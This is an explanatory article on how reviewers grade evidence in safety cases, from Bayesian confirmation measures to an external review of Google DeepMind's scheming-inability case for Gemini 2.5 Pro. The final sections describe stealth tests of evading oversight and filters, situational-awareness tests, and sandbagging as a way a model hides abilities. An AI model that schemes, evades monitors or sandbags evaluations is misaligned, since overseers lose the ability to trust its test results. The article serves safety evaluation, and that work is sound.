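# Qualitative grades of evidence in safety-case review, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation

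## Safety cases and the five grades

Qualitative grades of evidence are short phrases, such as "weak confirmation", that reviewers use to state how strongly evidence supports a claim in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers have written safety cases since the 1970s, and the companies developing the most capable AI systems have recently begun to write them too.

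One set of five grades comes from Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument relies heavily on tests that the model failed. Barrett's team graded how far those failures supported the company's claims, using a qualitative scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

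### What a safety case looks like

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard on safety cases asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" in a given application and environment. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, quoted the standard when it set out its own plans in 2024. In practice, a safety case is a tree with one claim at the top. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Subclaims support the top claim, further subclaims support those, and the lowest level is evidence, which consists of observations, measurements or analyses offered in support of a claim. Each step of the tree comes with a written reason why the lower items support the higher one.

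*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a small example. Engineers have run many random tests on a program and want to rely on the results. The example's top claim is that the whole test process is sound. One subclaim is that the engineers have a sound test oracle, which is their means of judging whether each test came out right. The evidence for this subclaim is that they validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system.

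Besides the subclaim about the oracle, two others state that the test procedure is sound and that the software being tested is the actual software. Even together, the three do not quite establish the top claim. Someone must also show, with separate evidence, that nothing else could spoil a test campaign. In a complete safety case, the whole fragment would sit far down, under a claim about reliability that is itself under a claim about safety.

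### Who writes it and who reviews it

The developer of the system writes the case, and assessors decide whether to accept it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assessors review the developer's argument rather than rebuild it, though they may commission their own analyses. The assessors are a separate party because people who have spent months building a case for their own product tend to read new information in its favour, and they usually have money or a launch date at stake.

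In AI, the writing of safety cases has moved ahead of their review. AISI expected developers to write the cases, but in August 2024 it thought nobody could yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those available then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the term still often describes a goal more than a finished document.

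Outside review depends largely on goodwill. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the country's framework, and notes that AISI is not a regulator. The evaluation group METR has reviewed risk reports by the AI company Anthropic, and Barrett and colleagues name those reviews as the closest work to their own. Six people carried out Barrett and colleagues' review, each working about a day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from what the company had published. A grade from such a team is therefore an outside judgement of tests that others designed and ran.

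### Assurance 2.0

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and assessing safety cases. Bloomfield is also a co-author of the DeepMind review. The first step is to check the logic. In a sound argument, the subclaims must guarantee the claim above them; if they merely suggest it, a subclaim is missing or the step is a mistake. At the bottom of the tree, claims rest on observations, and no rule of inference can settle how persuasive a batch of test results should be. Assurance 2.0 therefore calls for weighing the evidence at this level, where the grades apply.

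Throughout, the reviewers record defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument if they held. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, as a failed test contradicts a claim that the program never fails. Others undermine only the support for the claim, such as a doubt that there was enough testing. The developer has to refute each defeater, repair the case, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk that is too small to matter. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the work finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

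This method is demanding, and few people seem to rely on it yet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) mentions a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still applies it to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, because it is one of the most developed approaches for quantifying confidence.

### Measured claims and useful claims

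Evidence enters an Assurance 2.0 argument in two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a measured claim, which states what the evidence directly shows. The second goes from the measured claim to a useful claim, which the rest of the argument relies on.

The standard example, which appears in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), again comes from software testing. The measured claim is that testing achieved a certain level of MC/DC coverage and found no faults. MC/DC is a strict criterion from aviation software that requires the tests to show that every condition in the program's branching decisions can change the outcome by itself. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that no input could run. Anyone can confirm the measured claim from the test records, but inferring the useful claim requires a theory of what such coverage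 guarantees, and the theory may itself need defending.

The second step, from the measured claim to the useful claim, is the one that goes wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Examiners counted bullet holes in the aircraft that came back and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count covered only planes that had survived, it showed that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. The measured claim, about damage to returning planes, was correct. The mistake was to conclude from it that the fuselage needed the armour, which is a claim about survival.

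Evidence can also completely establish the measured claim without making the useful one any more or less probable. For example, showing that a drawn card is an ace doesn't change the probability that it is red, because half the aces are red and so is half the pack.

When a safety case is about what an AI model cannot do, the evidence is that the model failed particular tests, but the useful claim is that it lacks the ability in deployment. Most of the disagreement about such cases is over how well the test results support that claim. Barrett and colleagues gave the useful claims a lower grade than the narrow claims about test performance.

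### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

We can use probability to describe how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Returning to the test oracle example, with invented figures, suppose we pick one oracle at random from 200 that look the same from the outside, of which 100 are sound and 100 are unsound. Let C be the claim that this oracle is sound. Before anyone checks it, the probability of C is 50%. This is the prior probability, P(C).

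The engineers then validate all 200 oracles, and 90 sound ones and 30 unsound ones pass. The evidence, E, is that the chosen oracle passes. Since 90 of the 120 passing oracles are sound, the probability that the chosen one is sound rises to 90/120, or 75%. This is the posterior probability, P(C|E), the probability of the claim given the evidence.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the counterclaim, not-C, is true.

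P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) = 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

A pass is three times as probable from a sound oracle as from an unsound one, which is a ratio of 3. Evidence confirms a claim (raises its probability) when this ratio is above 1, disconfirms it (lowers its probability) when the ratio is below 1, and makes no difference when the ratio is exactly 1.

A critic should look at the bottom half of this fraction, the probability that an unsound oracle would pass validation, because it is easy to consider only that a sound one very probably would. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the example, the engineers had validated the oracle against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. An oracle that gets only the changed requirements wrong would still pass a check against the old ones. Suppose that all 100 unsound oracles are of this kind, so that 90 of them pass as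 well. Then the ratio is 0.90/0.90, which is 1, and the posterior drops back to 50%. The validation was extensive and at first seemed to deserve the word "high", but Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude that the oracle evidence has no value unless somebody can say more about the oracle and the requirements.

### The five grades

Barrett and colleagues put this same question to each body of evidence in the DeepMind case: would the evidence be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false? They report the answer in one of five categories:

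- strong confirmation
- moderate confirmation
- weak confirmation
- mixed or neutral
- disconfirmation

The three grades of confirmation correspond to likelihood ratios above 1, ranging from far above to slightly above. Mixed or neutral evidence has a ratio of about 1, either because it has no bearing on the claim or because its parts offset each other. Disconfirming evidence has a ratio below 1. The scale therefore has three grades for evidence in favour and only one for evidence against. The reviewers assigned no numbers to the grades because they thought the probabilities were too subjective, and the separate tests too entangled with one another, for numbers to mean much.

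They also warn that the grades express "comparative evidential force, not posterior probabilities that a claim is true". A grade compares how well the claim and the counterclaim would each account for the evidence. It does not indicate how believable the claim was to begin with.

Suppose the first validation exercise still has a likelihood ratio of 3, but only 20 of the 200 oracles are sound. Then 18 sound oracles and 54 unsound ones pass, so the probability that an oracle that has passed is sound is 18/72, or 25%. The evidence is as strong as before and would get the same grade, but the claim is now probably false. Conversely, a claim that everybody already believed can be very probable even when the evidence adds almost nothing. "Moderate confirmation" therefore describes the strength of the evidence, and a reader who takes it to mean "moderately probable" has assumed a prior without noticing.

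The scheme dates from the April 2026 review, but its underlying ideas are old. Alan Turing and I. J. Good weighed evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in their codebreaking during the Second World War, and philosophers have since proposed many rival measures of confirmation. Bloomfield and Rushby brought these measures into safety cases, and by 2020 they were recommending that assessors in most cases settle for words such as "low", "medium" and "high". In 2024 they suggested a longer scale, from "certain" down to "very surprised", for rating the probabilities that go into a measure of confirmation. Each phrase had a representative number so that the measure could still be calculated. Barrett and colleagues instead use words for the result of the weighing and leave out the calculation.

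## What a grade measures

The strength of the evidence for a claim is different from the claim's probability, so a claim can be improbable despite strong evidence for it, or probable despite weak evidence.

Consider two claims about equipment on a boat, with invented figures. The first is that a backup battery works. The assessor is already 90% sure of this, because most batteries of this make do, and then inspects the battery and sees no damage. About 92% of working batteries look undamaged, but so do 72% of dead ones, so the inspection raises the probability only to 92%. The second claim is that a cheap sensor is watertight. Only 10% of these sensors are, but this one still works after an hour in a tank of water. Since 90% of watertight sensors pass this test and 10% of leaky ones do, the probability that it is watertight rises from 10% to 50%.

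The battery claim ends up far more probable, even though the evidence for it is far weaker. Its likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.72, or about 1.3, compared with 0.90/0.10, or 9, for the tank sensor. The battery is therefore the better choice for someone who must rely on one of the two tonight, but the tank check is the one more worth repeating on the next delivery.

### Firm and firmer

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated these two quantities in his work on the logic of confirmation. Confirming a claim can mean making it firm, so that it is probable given the evidence, or making it firmer, so that it is more probable than before. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon noted that the first edition of Carnap's work, published in 1950, was unclear about the distinction.

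Maher (2005) calls the two senses absolute and incremental confirmation, and argues that Carl Hempel mixed them up in a classic essay. Hempel held that a black raven confirms the claim that all ravens are black. This must be incremental confirmation, because one bird can't make a claim about all ravens probable. But Hempel also held that the claims a piece of evidence confirms must be consistent with one another. This holds only for absolute confirmation, since two incompatible claims can't both be more probable than not, but the same evidence can raise the probability of both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient with an unexplained infection does not respond to antibiotics. This counts against bacteria, and so supports several viral diagnoses at once, even if they exclude each other.

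When an AI model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability. It also raises the probability that the model has the ability and is hiding it, which researchers call sandbagging. Both become more likely because the failure is evidence against a third possibility, that the model has the ability and shows it. A reviewer can therefore grade the failed test as confirming inability even though it does nothing to rule out sandbagging.

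If a piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim, its absence must lower it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who breaks this rule by taking a child's report of abuse as evidence of guilt, when a denial would have counted as evidence of guilt too, on the theory that violence had prompted it. Likewise, a reviewer who would count success on a test as evidence that a model has an ability must count failure as at least slight evidence that it doesn't.

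Barrett and colleagues use "confirmation" to mean making a claim firmer, so evidence that lowers a claim's probability from 99% to 95% gets the grade "disconfirmation", even though the claim is still very probable. The statistician I. J. Good insisted on the same point in 1968.

### What kind of scale it is

Carnap also sorted concepts of confirmation by how much detail they give. A classificatory concept only classes evidence as confirming a claim, disconfirming it or doing neither. A comparative concept ranks two pieces of evidence by how strongly they confirm. A quantitative concept assigns a number to the degree of confirmation.

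The five-grade scale is comparative, but it contains Carnap's simpler classification of evidence as confirming, neutral or disconfirming, which can be recovered by merging the three grades of confirmation. Evidence graded "strong" confirms its claim more than evidence graded "weak", but two bodies of evidence with the same grade may differ a good deal in strength. The scale also does not specify the distance between grades, so the step from weak to moderate might be larger or smaller than the step from moderate to strong. Disconfirming evidence is classified but not ranked, so a test result that slightly lowers the probability of a claim gets the same grade as one that refutes it.

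Even the simple classification takes some care, because evidence that looks like an instance of a claim can count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) retell an example of Good's in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Suppose we know we live in one of two worlds. One has a hundred black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has a thousand black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, where not all ravens are black. The black raven is therefore good evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, but we can only tell this because we know what birds each world contains.

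### Four measures

To say how much a piece of evidence confirms a claim, one needs a formula, and philosophers have proposed many. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss four main ones, from John Maynard Keynes (1921), Ellery Eells (1982), Good, who developed his with Turing, and John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim (1952):

Keynes = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

Eells = P(C|E) − P(C)

Good = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) ]

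Kemeny and Oppenheim = [ P(E|C) − P(E|not-C) ] / [ P(E|C) + P(E|not-C) ]

All four measures are positive for confirmation, zero for neutral evidence and negative for disconfirmation. Keynes's and Good's measures use a logarithm so that neutral evidence scores zero.

Keynes's and Eells's measures both require an assessor to estimate how probable the claim was before the evidence and how probable it is now; Keynes's takes the ratio of the two and Eells's takes the difference. For Good's measure, and for Kemeny and Oppenheim's, the assessor instead estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. In slides from the same project, *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, Rushby (2022) says that Keynes's measure is about how much the evidence increases one's confidence, and Good's is about how well it distinguishes the claim from the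 counterclaim.

Many people find it easier to estimate the probability of a concrete observation given a claim than the probability of the claim given the observation. Keynes's measure can also be written as log [ P(E|C) / P(E) ], which uses the easier estimate and must give the same value as the original. For the sensor, the original ratio is 0.50/0.10, or 5. The tank test had an 18% chance of success overall, so the second ratio is 0.90/0.18, also 5. If an assessor had put the overall chance at 60%, the second ratio would have been 1.5, and the assessor would have needed to work out which of the four estimates was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the two forms in this way to check that estimates are consistent.

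For the battery and the sensor, all four measures agree (the logarithms here are to base 10):

| Measure | Battery, 90% to 92% | Sensor, 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Eells | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Good | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure always ranks cases in the same order as Good's. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, point out that if r is the likelihood ratio, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is (r − 1)/(r + 1), which goes up whenever r does. The practical difference is that Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure runs from −1 to 1, whereas Good's has no upper limit.

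### Good's measure as a change in odds

Good's measure seems to leave out the prior and posterior probabilities altogether, but it is also a measure of how far the evidence moves belief. Bayes' theorem gives

P(E|C) = P(C|E) × P(E) / P(C)

P(E|not-C) = P(not-C|E) × P(E) / P(not-C)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) = [ P(C|E) / P(not-C|E) ] / [ P(C) / P(not-C) ]

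The probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation is the odds on the claim. The top of the right-hand side is thus the posterior odds and the bottom is the prior odds, so

Good = log ( posterior odds / prior odds )

The odds that the sensor is watertight rose from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9. The odds on the battery rose from 9:1 to 11.5:1, a factor of about 1.3. These factors are again the likelihood ratios, and their logarithms are the weights of evidence.

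Reviewers who disagree about the prior can still agree on the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 multiplies the odds of a claim by 9 whatever the prior, but the change in probability depends heavily on the prior. The same evidence raises a claim from 1% to 8%, from 10% to 50%, or from 90% to 99%, so it would get three different scores on Eells's measure. Barrett's team asked about the likelihood ratio, so their grades are best read as rough values of Good's measure.

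A grade still depends somewhat on prior beliefs. A sensor can leak because it has a hairline crack or because it has no seal at all, and only the cracked one is likely to survive an hour in the tank. To estimate how likely a leaky sensor is to survive, the assessor needs some idea of how common each fault is. This can be hard with AI models, because a claim that a model can't do something can be false in many ways, and nobody has counted how often each occurs.

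### Conditions on a measure

Bloomfield and Rushby want a measure to satisfy three conditions. It should depend only on the prior and posterior probabilities of the claim. It should rise with the posterior when the prior is fixed. When the posterior is fixed, it should fall as the prior rises, because less of the posterior is then due to the evidence. The odds form shows that Good's measure meets all three conditions, and so do the other measures in the table.

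A measure that Carnap himself proposed does not:

Carnap = P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)

Carnap's measure equals Eells's measure multiplied by P(E), so it also depends on how probable the evidence was, and facts unrelated to the claim can change it. For the sensor, it is 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.072. If the engineer also tosses a coin during the test and records heads, the evidence becomes "the sensor survived and the coin landed heads", which is half as probable. The sensor is still 50% likely to be watertight, but Carnap's measure falls to 0.036. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the measure because including or omitting irrelevant details could change a report's score.

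Crupi and colleagues observe that learning that a drawn card is a jack confirms that it is a face card more than learning that it is not a jack disconfirms it, because every jack is a face card but a card that is not a jack could still be one. Another odd feature of Carnap's formula is that it makes these two effects exactly equal in size. That would be a poor fit for safety work, where one failure can refute the claim that a program never fails and one success barely supports it.

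There is a fourth condition, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as optional. Suppose two claims are independent of each other, both before and after the evidence. If the measure for each is above some level, the measure for the two claims together should be above it as well, and the same should hold for being below it. Good's measure violates this. Take two independent claims that each go from 10% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 9. The claim that both are true goes from 1% to 25%, a ratio of 33, so by Good's measure the evidence confirms the pair much more than it confirms either member. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that avoids this result:

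Shogenji = 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C)

This is 0.70 for each claim and for the pair. Shogenji calls measures that meet all four conditions "justification measures", and they all rank cases in the same order. In Shogenji's view, only these measures help to add true beliefs while removing false ones. Bloomfield and Rushby are satisfied with the first three conditions, because an assurance case needs strong support for its claims and they expect the measures to agree when support is strong.

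### When the measures disagree

Suppose the assessor runs the battery down under full load instead of looking at it, and this raises the probability that it works from 90% to 99%. The sensor gets a short dip instead of an hour in the tank, which raises the probability that it is watertight from 10% to 30%. The battery test is much stronger by Good's measure, with a likelihood ratio of 11 against about 3.9 for the dip. The dip is stronger by Eells's measure, because it adds 20 percentage points and the battery test adds only 9. The dip is also stronger by Keynes's measure, but the battery test is stronger by Shogenji's.

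Crupi and colleagues constructed four cases that eight measures rank in eight different orders. The table below shows their cases with four of the measures, leaving out the logarithms. The last column is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For example, evidence that raises the probability from 50% to 75% removes half the doubt.

| Claim goes from | Points gained (Eells) | Ratio of probabilities (Keynes) | Likelihood ratio (Good) | Doubt removed |
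|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 32% | 30 | 16 | 23 | 31% |
| 15% to 48% | 33 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 39% |
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 70% to 98% | 28 | 1.4 | 21 | 93% |

Keynes's ratio and the share of doubt removed rank the four cases in opposite orders, so no choice of cut-offs will reconcile their grades. If the two measures gave different numbers but the same order, reviewers could get the same grades from either by moving the cut-offs.

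Branden Fitelson showed in 1999 that several well-known arguments in the philosophy of science work with some measures of confirmation and fail with others, often without their authors noticing. He prefers the likelihood ratio, which other philosophers have since defended too. Eells's difference also has advocates, and *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000) describes it as the most standard measure. Alan Hájek and James Joyce suggest that the measures may capture distinct and complementary notions of support, in which case no single measure is the correct one. A few writers, including Colin Howson, take the dispute as a reason to doubt that confirmation can be measured numerically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some consensus that Keynes's ratio faces compelling objections.

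Crupi and colleagues argue that a measure should extend ordinary logic, so that evidence which proves a claim always scores higher than evidence which doesn't. Eells's difference fails this test because proving a claim that was already 99% probable adds only one percentage point, while the hour in the tank adds 40 without proving anything. The likelihood ratio passes, and so does a measure they call Z, which is the share of doubt removed when evidence confirms a claim and the share of belief removed when it disconfirms one. They arrived at Z by rescaling seven rival measures so that conclusive evidence always scored the maximum, which turned all seven into the same formula.

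For grading evidence, the likelihood ratio still has an advantage over Z, because Z changes with the claim's starting probability. The hour in the tank removes 44% of the doubt when the claim starts at 10%, and would remove 88% if it started at 90%, though the test is no better. A reviewer who wants the grade to describe the evidence, and to leave the prior to someone else, should use the likelihood ratio.

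Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures rank some cases differently, but reply that assurance requires strong confirmation, and that all the measures are likely to agree when confirmation is strong. They also see some value in having several measures, since assessors must consider the evidence from a different perspective with each formula.

The reply holds for claims that start out improbable but fails for those that start out probable. If evidence takes a claim from 90% to 99.9%, the likelihood ratio is 111, which is very strong by any ordinary standard, yet Eells's measure is only 0.10 and Keynes's is 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby run into a milder form of the problem. In their example, an expert goes from neutral about a claim, at 50%, to confident, at 90%. Keynes's measure is 0.26, which they describe as "rather lukewarm". But a claim that starts at 50% can at most double in probability,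 so Keynes's measure cannot exceed 0.30 here. The likelihood ratio is 9, the same as for the sensor in the tank. They advise turning to Good's measure when Keynes's looks weak, and here it gives a much more favourable result.

The developer and perhaps the reviewers often already find the claims in a safety case believable. For such claims, the same evidence can look strong or weak depending on the measure, so reviewers should state which measure their grades refer to.

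### Whether people weigh evidence this way

Reviewers who grade in words usually don't calculate anything, so their grades are only as good as their intuitive sense of how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Psychologists have tested whether people have such a sense.

A simple example shows the difference between support and probability. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) describe a set of black and white shapes in which a third of all the shapes, but half of the circles, are black. If someone draws a shape and learns that it is a circle, black and white become equally probable. Yet the news supported black, which rose from 33%, and counted against white, which fell from 67%. Mangiarulo and colleagues report that in a 2007 experiment by Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and others, a measure built on the likelihood ratio captured people's untrained judgements of this kind of impact.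 Crupi and colleagues ran their own comparison and argue that Z does better. Rusconi et al. name the likelihood-ratio family and Z as the two standards that studies have backed both theoretically and empirically. It is not settled which describes people better, but both measure the change in belief rather than the resulting level of belief.

Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007), in *Determinants of confirmation*, showed experimentally that people's judgements of support sometimes depend on something besides the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis, so these formulas may not capture everything people respond to. Their follow-up, *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, found the same effect within a single subject area, which suggests that it isn't just due to people weighing evidence differently in different areas. As its title indicates, second-order probability,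 or how sure people are of the probabilities themselves, affects their judgements. This could easily affect the review of a safety case, because a reviewer who calls evidence "weak" may mean either that the likelihood ratio is small or that it might be large but rests on guesswork.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are so inclined to judge how strongly evidence supports a claim that they do it even when asked for a probability, and that this explains two famous errors.

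In the Linda problem, psychologists describe Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then ask whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

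Some invented numbers show how the explanation works. Suppose that, before the description, Linda has a 2% chance of being a bank teller and, independently, a 20% chance of being an active feminist. The description raises the chance that she is a feminist to 80% and leaves the chance that she is a bank teller unchanged. The probability that she is a feminist bank teller then rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, a likelihood ratio of about 4, while the probability that she is a bank teller stays at 2%, a ratio of 1. The longer claim is still less probable, but the description supports it better, so people's answer makes sense if they are reporting support.

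Bloomfield and Rushby go too far in concluding that this refutes the charge of a fallacy. The question was about probability, and anyone who bet on the longer claim would do worse than someone who bet on the shorter one at the same odds. To clear people of error, one would have to show that they had good reason to read the question as one about support. The experiments on impact make it plausible that people confuse probability with support, but people in those experiments were already judging impact. Bloomfield and Rushby also do not rely on this defence in their own field. They say an assessor should not accept the claim that Linda is a feminist bank teller, because nothing in the description shows that she works in a bank.

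The other error concerns base rates. A disease affects 1% of a population, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. People are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The correct answer is about 9%, because healthy people with false positives greatly outnumber the sick. The average answer is 85%. Researchers usually explain this by saying that people ignore how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest instead that people sense strong positive support and choose a large number to express it.

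The arithmetic partly supports this idea. The likelihood ratio is 10, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure comes to 0.82, close to 85%. Eells's measure does not fit, because the probability rises by only eight points. The usual explanation fits just as well, since a person who forgot the 1% and treated the disease as a 50-50 matter would arrive at 91%. Changing the rarity of the disease would not separate the two accounts, because neither Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure nor the forgetful person's answer depends on the base rate. A better test would be to ask the same people for both the probability of disease and the strength of the evidence, and see whether they gave the same answer twice. Bloomfield and Rushby cite no such experiment, so their account of the base-rate error is a conjecture. Their practical advice does not depend on it. They want people who build or assess safety cases to be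 explicit about whether they are judging probability or confirmation, and to apply Bayes' rule in cases like this one, using representative numbers if they have only verbal estimates.

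## How reviewers graded Google DeepMind's evidence

Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it was misaligned, meaning it had aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to act on bad aims. It did not try to show that the model's aims were good, which is a harder problem.

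DeepMind's argument rests on two claims. The first is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness before it could do severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the routes to harm that DeepMind had in mind, which are sabotage of code, research and decisions. The second claim, based on test results, is that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, which would be enough to rule out severe harm if the first claim is right.

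*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the five grades only to the test results. The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim about what severe harm requires. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required skill at covert behaviour. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both incidents count against DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, although they were accidents rather than sabotage. If that premise is wrong, a model might do severe harm without much stealth, and even conclusive proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked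 stealth would not establish the top claim.

### What the tests measured

DeepMind's stealth suite has five challenges. In each, researchers give the model an objective to achieve without raising suspicion and compare its score with those of people who attempted the same challenge. In one, the model handles customer support tickets under company rules while a separate system checks for violations.

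The eleven challenges in the situational awareness suite measure whether the model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular environment and act on its conclusions. In one, a setting limits how much text the model can write at a time, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes it.

DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives scores for a March 2025 preview of the model, which had 50 attempts at each challenge. DeepMind counted it as solving two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. Only two of those three counted as solved, so a single success in 50 was evidently not enough.

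The stealth scores were more mixed. Success rates were low on three challenges, but about 44% on Decision Sabotage and about 35% on Oversight Pattern, which DeepMind describes as similar to human performance. DeepMind called the results poor for situational awareness and moderate for stealth, and concluded that the model was not competent enough at both together to reach the capability level that would call for extra precautions.

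Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, first with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges that Google still ran. The published grades apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reviewer of a newer model would have to weigh new results.

### From a claim to a grade

Two members of Barrett's team weighed the test evidence. They took one claim at a time from DeepMind's argument, such as the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth, and compared it with its counterclaim.

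They did this along three dimensions. Proxy validity is about the tests themselves, and whether they measure the ability they stand in for. Benchmark performance is about the scores, and whether they robustly show that the model does badly on the tests. Transfer is about how far those scores support the claim that the model lacks the ability in deployment. An appendix to the review grades one claim per dimension for each suite:

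| Dimension | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | The tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires: **moderate** | A model that fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness: **weak** |
| Benchmark performance | The model does worse than people on the tasks: **moderate** | The model fails the tasks: **moderate** |
| Transfer | The model lacks top human-level stealth: **weak** | The model lacks sufficient situational awareness: **weak** |

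The main text of the review condenses these judgements into four results:

- The stealth evidence moderately confirms that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks.
- The same evidence only weakly confirms that the model lacks such stealth in deployment.
- The situational awareness evidence moderately confirms that current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours that the suite measures.
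- The same evidence only weakly confirms that they lack basic situational awareness in deployment.

The reviewers gave only two grades, "moderate" and "weak." They did not rate any body of evidence as strong confirmation, neutral, or disconfirming.

The situational awareness suite gets a lower grade for proxy validity than the stealth suite, which is unsurprising because its claim is stronger. For stealth, the claim is only that the tasks reflect the right ability, which could be true even if many capable models would fail them. For situational awareness, the claim is that a model that fails the tasks lacks the ability, which already includes most of the inference from the tests to deployment.

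The reviewers give a short reason for each grade. For the two transfer claims, the reason covers both halves of the likelihood ratio. The failures would be expected if the model lacked the ability, but a capable model might have produced them too. For the other four claims, the reason covers only how likely the evidence is if the claim is true. For example, the reason for the grade on the claim that the model does worse than people is that weak performance would be expected if the claim were true. The same reason would fit a grade of strong confirmation or neutral evidence, so readers have to look in the reviewers' longer discussion of the individual tasks for how likely the evidence is if the claim is false.

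### The stealth evidence

The reviewers give most weight to two of the five stealth tasks. One tests whether the model can carry out a cover-up from start to finish, and the other tests whether it can get text past an automated filter. A model with the stealth ability of top humans should have done clearly better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Its poor scores are therefore much more likely if it lacks that ability than if it has it.

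The customer support task contributes less evidence. It is the suite's main test of strategy over a long series of steps, so a model could fail it through poor planning, weak exploration or bad handling of risk, however good it was at concealment. This seems a real possibility, because DeepMind reports that the model often failed to find a credible strategy and sometimes struggled with planning and long-horizon reasoning.

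The reviewers are inconsistent about the other two tasks, Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern, on which the model scored about as well as people. In the appendix on grading, they call both tasks weak evidence about stealth, because persuasiveness, speed, loose oversight or hurried users could explain the scores. In the next appendix, which argues against DeepMind's use of the tests, they count both results as weak evidence against the inability claim.

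The second reading seems better. A model with top human-level stealth is only somewhat more likely to match people on a stealth task than a model without it, because the people DeepMind tested were not necessarily among the best. On that reading, the suite contains two results that favour the claim, one that is barely relevant to it and two that count slightly against it. "Weak confirmation" is still a reasonable grade for the whole suite, but the evidence is closer to "mixed" than the appendix on grading suggests.

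The scores also fit poorly with the claim, which the reviewers graded "moderate", that the model does worse than people on the tasks. The model did about as well as people on two of the five tasks, and DeepMind had acknowledged that its human baselines were few and noisy. The scores better fit the main text's version of the claim, that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth, because this version requires only some clear failures and the model had low success rates on three tasks.

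### The situational awareness evidence

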